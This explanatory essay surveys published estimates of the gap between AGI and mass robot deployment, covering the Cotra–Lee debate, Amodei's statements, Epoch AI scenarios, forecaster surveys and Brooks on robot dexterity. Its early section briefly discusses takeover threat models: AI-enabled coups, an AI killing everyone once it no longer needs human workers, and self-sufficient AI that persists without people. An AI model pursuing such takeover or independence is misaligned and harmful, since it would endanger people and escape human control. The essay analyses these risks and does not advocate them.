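# Longer published estimates of the lag between AGI and mass robot deployment

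## What the lag measures

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people across all mental work. Here it means AI able to do essentially all the work a person can do remotely through a computer. Such a system could keep a company's books, write its software and design its next factory, but it would need a machine to unload a lorry or change the sheets on a hospital bed. Mass robot deployment means robots doing physical work in numbers comparable to a national or world workforce, from about 100 million machines to a billion. The lag is the time from AGI to that point. Some forecasters expect it to last about ten years or more (the long-lag view), while others expect about five years or less (the short-lag view).

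Much of the reason to expect a lag is that software is easy to copy and robots are not. Once a developer has trained a capable AI, it can start millions of copies on computers that already exist. Every robot needs its own motors, gears, battery and hands, all of which have to be manufactured. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025. The industry took decades to reach that number, which is a twentieth of the lower threshold for mass deployment.

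Robots' physical skills will probably come late too. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, points out that office work leaves documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings for an AI to learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Physical tasks are also more varied than, say, AI research, and involve real-world frictions that purely virtual tasks avoid. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. These points support the prediction that cognitive work will be automated before physical work, but they are much weaker evidence for how many years will separate the two.

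Those years matter for the distribution of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) argues that even a dictator needs soldiers, police, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. Whoever controls a powerful AI will depend on these people until robots can replace them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argues in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, that if an AI killed everyone while it still needed people to run the power stations, it would also destroy itself. The protection against coups could end well before the lag does, though. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a robot force far smaller than 100 million machines might be enough for one.

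### The machines

A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. This shape is useful because most tools, stairs and workbenches already fit the human body. Humanoids are still rare. An IFR release, which LiveNews.co.nz reprinted as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), put sales of full-size models at about 7,000 in 2025. Other types are much more common, including the jointed arms in car factories, four-legged machines that inspect and guard sites, drones, and wheeled robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made some 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them robot vacuum cleaners. Three years of that output would come to nearly 100 million machines, but few people would call that mass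 deployment, so the threshold only makes sense for robots that can take over a good part of a manual worker's job.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. This lets a company put a robot to work before its software can control it unaided. It also produces training data. The operator moves a matching arm, a virtual-reality controller or even a phone, and the system records what the robot saw and did. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of such data, recommends teleoperation over scripted movements for tasks involving contact and constant small corrections.

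Much of this data goes into robot foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on many tasks and robots. They should be able to control machines they were not specially built for. Such a model typically takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements (*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, 2026). Wu, Lu and colleagues trained one on recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot, totaling around 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work (*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, 2026). Another, π0.5, combines data from several robots with material from the web so that it can handle objects in homes it has never seen, according to *RoboColosseum* (2026).

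### Where the interval begins and ends

AGI can exist in a laboratory years before it is widely used. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* (2023), from the newsletter Am I Stronger Yet?, describes a case in which the first human-level system costs $1,000 an hour to run, too much for most practical uses. If costs fall tenfold every two years, roughly the pace the newsletter derived from chip prices and better algorithms, the system takes six years to reach $1 an hour. Two people who agreed on all these dates, and on when mass robot deployment would happen, could still give lags six years apart if one counted from the first system and the other from when it reached $1 an hour.

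A third possible starting point is a working prototype of a robot that can do most of what a manual worker does, even if only one exists. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra about how soon machines could keep themselves going, the journalist Timothy B. Lee allows 10 to 20 years from such a prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Any time between AGI and the prototype must be added to that figure to get the full lag.

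Some definitions of AGI shorten the lag by including physical abilities. Scientific American's article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected general machines to grease a car as well as read Shakespeare, and that a later test requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. The paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Am I Stronger Yet? discusses, requires human-level robots in mass quantities at under $25 an hour, a definition that leaves almost no lag to forecast. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves it unclear whether physical work such as plumbing counts.

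The end of the lag can be defined in as many ways as the start. It may be when the first robots can profitably do a few kinds of job without a human operator, when production reaches several million a year, or when 100 million robots are in use. People easily confuse yearly production with the number in use. Factories that make 10 million robots a year need ten years to put 100 million to work, even if none wears out. If each robot lasts five years, the number in use levels off at 50 million.

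The most distant endpoint is full automation of physical work. Cotra describes this as self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems with enough mines, chip factories, power plants and robots to maintain and expand itself if every human died. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she divides progress toward it into adequacy, parity and supremacy. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can just barely keep it going alone. Farming has not reached it, despite tractors and combine harvesters, because output would fall to nothing without people. A sector reaches parity when losing the machines would slow it more than losing the people would, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. In principle, decades could separate adequacy from supremacy, although Cotra expects AI research to move through the stages quickly. Lee thinks the last of the human work will be slow to disappear,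 because the 1% of a job that a robot cannot do still requires a person on site, for example at a particular mine in Chile.

Between AGI and mass robot deployment, AI may begin directing human workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Neither end of the interval captures this large change. Lee thinks a society could in theory run this way a decade or longer before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Forethought roughly estimates that better direction, better-run firms and a shift of office workers into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. A forecaster can therefore expect both a long lag and a fast-growing physical economy.

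The length of the lag depends heavily on which events mark its start and end. For example, a hypothetical forecaster expects AGI in a laboratory in 2030 and in wide use by 2032. In her forecast, the first useful robots arrive in warehouses in 2033, and a prototype that can do most manual jobs follows in 2035. Factories make 5 million robots in 2038 and raise output by 60% each year after that, which brings the number in use past 100 million during 2043. Full automation arrives in 2050. The table gives the lag in years for each pair of endpoints.

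| End of the interval | From AGI in a laboratory (2030) | From AGI in wide use (2032) | From a working prototype (2035) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First useful robots (2033) | 3 | 1 | already past |
| Several million made a year (2038) | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 100 million in use (2043) | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Full automation (2050) | 20 | 18 | 15 |

She could tell one interviewer that the lag is 3 years, another 8 and a third 20 without changing her forecast. Readers would classify the 3-year answer as a short-lag view and the 20-year answer as a long-lag view. Her lag is 13 years when measured from AGI in a laboratory to 100 million robots in use.

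### Four stages that overlap

Getting from AGI to a robot workforce involves four stages: learning the skills, designing durable hardware, building factories and supply chains, and adoption by users and regulators. Forecasters disagree about which stage is slow.

Cotra suspects that current humanoids are of little use more because of their software than their bodies. If she is right, a much more intelligent AI might shorten this stage. Lee worries more about the hardware. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. A human body also works for decades and heals. A robot isn't worth buying, even with very clever software, if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down.

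Better software alone provides none of the buildings, production lines, trained staff or precision parts that factories need. Adoption is the hardest stage to quantify. The IFR release lists safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case among the obstacles to adopting humanoids. Lee recalls that Starship's pavement delivery robots worked well six years before the conversation and seemed to him about to be everywhere, but they still aren't. Cotra expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to add no more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist, but she is describing the AI industry's own supply chain, where buyers are keen and rich, and adoption may be slower in hospitals and on building sites.

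It is tempting to give each stage a length and add them up. Suppose the skills take four years, the hardware five, the factories six and adoption five. The sum is 20. But engineers can work on hardware while the models are still learning, and a manufacturer that expects success will break ground early. If the factory stage starts in year 3 and adoption in year 5, with the other two starting at once, everything is finished in year 10. In symbols, if stage *i* starts in year *s<sub>i</sub>* and takes *d<sub>i</sub>* years, then

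lag = max(*s<sub>i</sub>* + *d<sub>i</sub>*) − *t*<sub>AGI</sub>,

where the maximum picks out whichever stage finishes last and *t*<sub>AGI</sub> is the year AGI arrives.

Progress in one stage also speeds up the others. Robots already at work record data that trains the next model. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people fitted machines with bigger knobs. Overlapping the stages has risks, since a factory tooled for a robot that proves too fragile has to retool.

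The lag excludes work done before AGI arrives, so a later AGI date shortens it. If the invented forecaster moves AGI from 2030 to 2035 and keeps her date for 100 million robots at 2043, her lag drops from 13 years to 8, even though she is no more optimistic about robots.

### Stated, inferred and unconditional forecasts

Few people have published a figure for the lag itself. One of the plainest comes from Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, which predicts that capable robots will follow "within a few years at most" once AI can handle most knowledge work. This is a stated lag, and it is conditional on that AI having arrived. When a reader asked for the grounds, the author cited recent progress in robot software, the help such an AI could give, and the heavy investment that would follow, then admitted that this was all handwaving. The forecast covers only capable robots and gives no number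 of machines. Lee's 10 to 20 years is also a stated interval, but it is counted from the prototype.

An inferred lag comes from subtracting one date from another. In her later post, Cotra expects AI to become barely able to carry on AI research alone within a couple of years, to reach parity with people a couple of years after that, and to reach supremacy within another year, which makes about five years in total. She had earlier called self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years. Subtraction gives a lag of about five years, or less if self-sufficiency comes early. But she did not publish that number, and AI that surpasses people at AI research may still be unable to do all remote work. The method is less reliable when the two dates come from different people, because the result may be a gap that neither of them believes in. Even for a single forecaster, the difference between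 two median dates need not equal the median gap.

Some robotics forecasts do not consider AGI. The IFR expects factories to install 806,000 industrial robots in 2029, up from just over 600,000 in 2025, based on trade policy, ageing populations and steady technical improvement. This forecast is a useful baseline, since any surge would start from about that level of production. But it is poor evidence for a long lag, because the IFR did not consider how the arrival of AGI in, say, 2028 would affect orders.

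Some estimates assume capable robots already exist and leave AGI out. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025) asks how fast production could grow once robots can do many physical jobs. Denain and Rivière ask the same question but also assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. Both cover the factory stage well, but converting either into a lag from AGI requires adding the time from AGI to capable robots and then deciding how much AGI would speed up the expansion.

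Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes how a forecaster could answer the whole question. The forecaster would assume AI systems that can replace remote workers, specify how many there are, how fast they run and what machines they can control, and then estimate how long they would need to develop a given technology. The paper adds that almost nobody does this. Anyone who wants a figure for the lag mostly has to assemble it from forecasts made for other purposes.

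## Forecasts by analysts, company leaders and survey panels

In a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee differ by at least 40 years on when AI will become self-sufficient, or able to sustain itself without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening.

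Both forecasts are about full automation, which should come well after mass robot deployment. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to at least 100 million affordable robots is a closer measure of the lag. He thinks today's humanoids are nowhere near that prototype, which implies a lag of at least 10 years unless engineers build it before AGI arrives. His median of 50 years implies a far longer wait for full automation. Cotra recalls him writing on Twitter that it wouldn't surprise him if AI had the necessary mental abilities within 10 years. If it did, self-sufficiency at his median date would come about 40 years after those abilities.

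Cotra's forecast implies a short gap because she expects companies to automate mental and physical work side by side while AI becomes much more intelligent. Her forecast also requires fewer robots, since she pictures an AI population that relies on millions of bodies, well short of 100 million. She asked Lee whether he would extrapolate, as people do for solar panels and batteries, if everyone agreed the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. If production started at 10,000 robots a year and followed that trend, the total ever made would pass 5 million in the ninth year and 100 million in the fourteenth. So Cotra could be right about self-sufficiency within 10 years, and mass deployment could still be some way off.

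Part of her probability comes from the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people will direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines, which could come before ordinary robots. Her 10-year figure is therefore not a forecast for humanoids alone.

### Brains or bodies

Cotra thinks software is the main reason today's humanoids can do so little, and she expects the automation of physical work to follow the same path as that of mental work. Programmers first automated tasks such as arithmetic and chess one at a time, with special-purpose methods. Models trained on a very broad range of material then learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. In her view, factory robots and self-driving cars are still special-purpose systems, and developers have only recently begun to train robots broadly. If she is right, AGI could put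 existing humanoids to work almost at once, and the factories making them would already be growing.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers some support for this in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026. He points out that a person can learn to operate current robots remotely, while current AI models can't do so productively. The hardware is the same, so the difference must lie in the intelligence controlling it. But the same fact can count against Cotra. If a robot controlled by a person could do most manual jobs, companies could already hire operators in low-wage countries to clean hotels and stack shelves abroad, but very few do. Poor connections and poor feedback to the operator may explain some of this, but the limits of the robots' hands and the robots' price probably explain a good deal as well.

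Lee suggests that steel and plastic may be the wrong materials for robots. Nobody can build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and also lands on a branch, even though aeroplanes are more sophisticated than birds in some respects. A finger that heals after a cut may likewise require technology that doesn't exist, which he thinks could plausibly take decades to develop. He doesn't press the point hard, and grants that enough smart AI would probably find a solution.

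His firmer objection is the cost of repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and break down after a few days. Price and battery life tend to improve as production grows, but breakdowns can make even a cheap robot uneconomical. For a hypothetical $50,000 robot that works 4,000 hours a year for five years, the purchase price comes to $2.50 an hour. If it also needs a $2,000 repair every 100 hours, that adds $20 an hour, which would make it more expensive than a human worker in many countries.

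This is why Lee only partly accepts Cotra's invitation to extrapolate. He agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but says reliability is harder to forecast. His example is the robotaxi company Waymo. About ten years before the debate, its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and observers thought they could project when it would handle 99.99%. That required a hundredfold cut in errors, and it proved very hard to predict how long this would take. The example fits robots less well than it seems to, though, because Waymo's missing 1% was largely a software problem, which AGI should help with. AGI might also design a more durable elbow joint for a robot, but somebody would still have to run the joint for thousands of hours to find out whether it lasts.

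### The last of the human work

Lee expects most automation to come from single-purpose machines, because for most tasks there is already a simpler robot that is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and can do 90% of the work. For example, a person carries over a box of parts and a robot bolted to the floor does the rest. He thinks companies will go on to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs this way and hire people for what remains, such as climbing telephone poles or dragging fibre-optic cable through crawl spaces.

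Cotra asked whether an AI population with millions of robots could get by with only a few thousand human helpers. Lee said no and guessed that it would need something more like tens of millions, though he was unsure of the number. His argument is good against early self-sufficiency but much weaker against early mass deployment, because 100 million robots that each did 95% of a job would already be a robot workforce, even though the missing 5% would keep them from meeting Lee's criterion. His 50-year median is therefore the wrong figure to quote as an estimate of when robots will be common.

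Lee also points to tacit knowledge, meaning skill that workers have but have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the chip factories going again. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know some quirk of a particular machine, such as the settings that stop a particular fault.

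Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge before anyone vanishes, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts the first point. He suspects that most routine work in a chip factory is already automated, so replacing the staff would save some salaries without making the factory much faster. The remaining work is done by people like the engineer who comes in at night to fix a machine that only a few people understand. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so the profit would come from building more factories, for which there are too few trained people. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that the bottleneck is the expertise that is hard to write down.

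The thought experiment is severe because everybody disappears at once. During an ordinary robot build-up, the engineers are still there to correct the machines, wear cameras and answer questions. Tacit knowledge would slow such a build-up, since a new robot factory needs its own experts, but wouldn't stop it for decades.

### Amodei on the limits of intelligence

People often cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in support of a long lag because his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that the physical world will hold back even a very intelligent AI. The essay describes a system more capable than AGI defined as a remote worker. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and it can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control existing robots through a computer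 and could in theory design new ones.

He lists five things that would limit such a system:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to build and test, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence wouldn't change that much.
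- Some systems are chaotic, so that even a superb forecaster can see only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and fears. Amodei thinks these have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit on a chip.

At least three of these obstacles apply to robots. Engineers have to wait for endurance tests, recordings of physical work are scarce, and regulators may want to see a machine behave safely around children before they allow it into homes. But Amodei also argues that intelligence finds ways around most such obstacles over time, for instance by inventing faster experiments. He thinks it equally implausible that they would make superhuman AI nearly useless and that such AI would transform the world in days. The essay covers the 5 to 10 years after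 powerful AI arrives and is mostly about health, poverty, government and work. Robotics appears in a list of further applications that he leaves aside, so the essay supports neither a long nor a short estimate for robots.

He came much closer to giving one in the February 2026 interview. Patel asked whether robotics would be solved quickly once there was a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for powerful AI. Amodei replied that models might pick up the skills by training on video games or simulated robots and generalising from there, or by learning to use an unfamiliar machine through trying it out. Once they had the skills, they would transform both robot design and robot control. He expected the robotics industry to earn trillions of dollars after a delay that would be short but not zero, and then said, "maybe tack on another year or two."

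The year or two may be the gap between powerful AI and robots, or it may come on top of the time AI in general needs to spread through the economy. Earlier in the interview he put that time at one or two years, and said he could stretch it to five but was sceptical. The second reading therefore gives a total of two to four years in most cases, or up to seven if that spread takes five. All of these figures are inferences and assume that powerful AI already exists. They also concern revenue rather than the number of robots. At $20,000 a robot, $2 trillion of sales would be 100 million robots, so "trillions" could describe something close to mass deployment.

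Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, doesn't support a longer lag. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as expecting AI to be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues, a phrase that doesn't exclude manual work. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists swarms of fully autonomous weapons among the four technologies he fears autocracies could use against their own citizens. These weapons are a kind of robot, but a government could field them long before it had a robot workforce. Amodei's words support the short-lag view, so it is a mistake to cite him for a lag of ten years or more.

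### Robots within about three years

The most explicit timetable comes from *AI in 2040*, a podcast that Epoch AI recorded in 2025. Sevilla, the organisation's director, and Edelman, its head of data, try to predict what will happen if present trends continue. They expect AI to do every mental task as cheaply as a person by 2034 or 2035. Companies would then begin to build robots in earnest, and by 2038 there would be hundreds of millions of them, possibly billions. By about 2040, machines could replace nearly all human labour. The speakers themselves state the three-year interval from 2035 to 2038, which assumes that AI can already do all mental work.

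Investors fund the expansion. At $100,000 per robot, $100 billion buys a million machines. If those pay for themselves, investors spend $1 trillion on 10 million more, and then $10 trillion on 100 million. One of the two speakers suggests that even 100,000 robots might noticeably speed up robot production, since they could work in the robot factories. The speaker concedes that current humanoids are worse than people at the work, and that AI companies may have to wait longer than they are used to for the price to fall far enough.

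Sevilla and Edelman disagree about how much AI would help improve robots. One expects engineers to work much as they do now, building a version, watching how people use it and changing the next. The other thinks AI could run a million experiments in parallel, which might replace six or seven of these rounds. They don't resolve the disagreement, though it is crucial to their three-year estimate, because six rounds would take six years if each version needed a year of use before its faults showed up.

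The forecast's gap looks shorter than it would on a stricter count, for two reasons. First, both speakers place fine motor control among the last mental tasks that AI will master, so their 2035 system can already control a robot's hands. If AGI means a remote worker, it may arrive without that skill, and the time needed to learn it would count toward the lag. Second, the speakers describe their most likely scenario, not a median. One of them would put his median for the whole sequence perhaps a decade later, because he sees more ways for things to slow down than to speed up. The conversation was also fairly loose, and one speaker puts world car production at 100,000 a year, when it is around 90 million.

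*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is faster still. AI surpasses people at all mental work by the end of 2027, and robot factories multiply in special economic zones during 2028. That leaves about a year before large-scale production begins, and somewhat longer before 100 million robots are at work. The gap is short because a superintelligence designs the robots and plans the factories, and governments clear the way. If AI reached that level several years later, the robots would also arrive later and the gap would stay roughly the same. One of the Epoch pair thinks this kind of ending is basically right if AI research needs few large experiments, because automated researchers would then produce superintelligence almost immediately. Both think large experiments will more likely remain necessary.

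### Dates from surveys and prediction platforms

The largest recent survey collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, but the difference does not measure the lag between AGI and mass robot deployment.

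"Every task" already includes physical tasks. A machine that can do everything a plumber does, better than the plumber, can replace the plumber, so the dates for tasks and occupations should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, attributes the later date for occupations to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were dating when occupations become automatable, which also depends on what machines could do. More likely, the wording changed what respondents had in mind. "Task" suggests something short and well defined, while "occupation" suggests everything a person handles at work, including colleagues, customers and difficult days.

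The gap between the two dates also varies with the survey year and the percentile used. The survey conducted a year earlier put the dates at 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart. The gap therefore shrank by 35 years, to 69, in a single year, far more than any news about robots could justify. In the later survey, researchers gave a 10% chance to machines outperforming people at every task by 2027 and to full automation by 2037, a gap of only 10 years.

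*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer panel survey from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as AI on the market that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Such a system would be close to a remote worker. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. Assuming that happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047.

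Comparing groups shows how little subtraction can do here.

| Who answered | What AI or machines can do | Physical work included? | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters in an AI Futures Project survey, 2025 | Beat people at every cognitive task | No | 2030 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Outperform professionals at non-physical work | No | 2047 |
| Experts on the same panel, 2026 | Outperform professionals at non-physical work | No | 2050 |
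| AI researchers, 2023 | Outperform people at every task | Yes | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Take over every occupation | Yes | 2116 |

The first row comes from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, whose respondents tend to expect fast progress. Subtracting its date from the researchers' 2047 gives a lag of 17 years. Subtracting the panel experts' 2050 instead gives minus 3 years, which would mean that machines master all physical and mental work before they master the mental part. The answers differ far more between groups than between mental and physical work. To learn anything about the lag, survey designers would have to ask the same people for both dates or, better, ask how many years they expect between them.

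*Laborers and Movers*, on the prediction platform Metaculus, collects forecasts of American employment in manual jobs up to 2035. Ľuboš Saloky, one of the platform's professional forecasters, thinks humanoids are still experimental because they are slow, expensive and power-hungry, and have poor perception and dexterity, but he sees almost unlimited potential once they mature. Another, Yann Riviere, adds that replacing 7 million workers would take a great many robots, however capable they were. A third expects real effects in the near term. These forecasts aren't conditional on AGI, so a small predicted job loss by 2035 could mean that forecasters expect either slow robot deployment or late AGI.

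The platform also has two long-running questions on AGI. A system can satisfy the weaker one by passing several tests on a screen, while the stronger one also requires it to assemble a model car from instructions using a robot. The difference between the community's two dates is an imperfect measure of how much longer robots will take, because the stronger question also includes a harder conversation test and other demands. A demonstration with one machine and one model car would also come at the start of the hardware and factory stages, with most of Lee's 10 to 20 years remaining.

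Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, take a different approach and put a number on the robots themselves. They split the arrival of AI that does most human work for under $25 an hour into ten steps, estimate the chance of each by 2043 assuming that the earlier steps succeed, and multiply:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × **0.60** × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

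The first three factors are the chances of finding the algorithms, getting AI to learn faster than people do, and running it cheaply enough. The fourth, in bold, is the chance that somebody invents cheap, good robots and scales up their production. The rest cover chip and power supply, regulation, deliberate delay, war, pandemics and depressions. The authors put the robot factor at 60%. They reasoned that present robots are much worse than human bodies and still fail at basic tasks after decades of work, but that the trend is encouraging and AGI would probably speed it up.

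The authors give cheap robots at scale a 60% chance, the same as finding the algorithms and higher than any other technical step. Their estimates imply a less than 4% chance that the first three steps all succeed by 2043, and if they do, it will probably be late in the period. If that happened in 2038, the 60% would mean that cheap robots were more likely than not to exist at scale within five years. This lag is an inference, since the authors set only a deadline and may not have imagined the case so precisely. Doubt about robots is also far from the main reason for their conclusion. Treating cheap robots as certain, with every other estimate unchanged, would raise the total only from 0.4% to about 0.7%.

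### Track records and interests

Most forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while AI experts did somewhat better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. The expert panel has also been too cautious. In an earlier round, its median member expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an OpenAI model scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed.

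These results concern software and don't carry over simply to robots. If experts predict AI too late but are roughly right about robots, the true lag is longer than their dates imply, because only AGI arrives earlier. If robots depend mainly on better software, both dates move earlier together. In Sevilla and Edelman's scenario, moving mental automation from 2035 to 2030 leaves the gap at three years if investors react in the same way, but widens it to eight if the robots still arrive in 2038. A good forecasting record on AI benchmarks doesn't show which of these to expect.

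There is much less evidence on how well people forecast machines in the physical world, and it favours caution. Lee once thought that delivery robots were about to be everywhere. In 2016, when several carmakers were promising cars that could drive themselves without human help, at least within set areas, by 2021, Allyn-Feuer correctly predicted that such cars would not be on the market or close to it by then. But he chose this example for a list of his successes, and he says that other predictions turned out worse. These few cases, nearly all about vehicles, are limited evidence. They also come from a period when engineers had no AGI to help them, and short-lag forecasters expect that help to be the main change.

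Forecasters' interests are easier to identify than to correct for. Amodei runs a company that raises money on the expectation of powerful AI, and that AI would be more valuable if robots followed within a year or two. He told Patel that he has a hunch powerful AI is one to three years away, but that he won't buy as much computing power as this would justify, because being wrong by a single year could bankrupt Anthropic. He is evidently less sure of the timing than his short answers suggest, and presumably less sure of the extra year or two for robots too. But an employer's interest doesn't always decide the forecast. Sanders was working at OpenAI when he and Allyn-Feuer put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%.

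## Roboticists' forecasts and the problem of dexterity

Roboticists disagree about the future of robots almost as widely as Cotra and Lee do. Much of the disagreement concerns dexterity, the ability to handle varied objects with fine control of motion and force. If dexterity takes decades to achieve, the lag could be long even with excellent AI, unless robots can do most manual work without dexterity.

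Humanoid companies promise robots that can replace people in manual jobs and do the work just as well for less money. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks says he thinks it is pure fantasy to expect this within decades. His research group at MIT began building humanoids in 1992, and his companies later developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and sold thousands of upper-body humanoids to factories.

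### Why touch matters

The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Researchers have since built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Humanoid companies hope to make progress through end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns to map inputs directly to outputs. They plan to train the network on many recordings of people using their hands, and expect it to learn to control robot hands.

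Brooks argues that in the three fields end-to-end learning has transformed (speech recognition, image labelling and language), engineers first put the input into a form that suited the task. For speech, they cut the microphone signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineers' work on which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image networks receive pixels arranged in a grid, and their early layers detect a pattern the same way wherever it appears, a design modelled on cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as fragments drawn from a set of about 50,000, and turn each fragment into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) that places it near fragments with similar uses.

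People have long been able to record sounds and pictures and play them back to someone far away, but they have no established way to do this with the feel of an object.

That matters because hands rely heavily on touch, not mainly on sight. A human hand has about 17,000 mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that respond to light pressure and its release, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and tension. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops a match, fails to pick it up from the table, and takes about four times as long.

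A video of the same woman would show where her fingers went but not how hard they pressed or when the match began to slip. Yet in 2025 two of the best-known humanoid developers, Figure and Tesla, were relying on video of people at work. Teleoperation also records the robot's own movements, but the operator usually feels almost nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks prefers an MIT experiment in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own. The person moves the robot's fingers by moving their own and feels some of the force at the robot's joints.

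He also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Their systems usually learn to choose each action from the current sensor readings. People seem to follow a plan, such as getting a match out, turning it round and striking it, and use touch to adjust each step.

Language is the weakest of Brooks's three examples. Models learn those lists of numbers from text, so engineers supplied less of the answer than they did for speech. Many researchers had also thought no machine could master language without experience of the world it describes, and Brooks says the results surprised him too. Sceptics about learning from video could be wrong in the same way. But language models had nearly the whole internet to learn from, and no comparable store of data on physical skill exists.

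### The danger of large walking robots

Brooks also objects to humanoid robots' legs. Human legs are springy and nearly walk by themselves, while a humanoid's legs are stiff, and powerful motors add energy to keep it upright whenever it begins to tip. If it still falls, its metal legs can swing fast enough to injure anyone nearby.

People who have stood next to a half-size humanoid may find this hard to believe, but the danger rises steeply with size. If a robot grows by a factor *s* in every direction, its mass grows by *s*³. Brooks reckons that the energy needed to keep it balanced grows at least as fast:

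1.5³ = 3.375 and 2³ = 8

A robot twice as tall therefore needs eight times the energy. It probably needs more, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only with the square of the robot's height, so the larger robot needs disproportionately thick and heavy legs. The calculation also leaves out the height of the fall. A toppling body releases energy in proportion to its mass times the distance it drops, so doubling the robot's size multiplies that energy by 2⁴, or 16. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size humanoid while it is walking.

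Safety is a serious obstacle in homes and hospitals. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine humanoids carrying coffee and laundry around overcrowded care homes in 2036, but warn that this will remain fiction without progress on safety. Lighter robots do less damage when they fall, but they can't help an old person out of bed. Safety standards require a red emergency stop button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot falls over without power.

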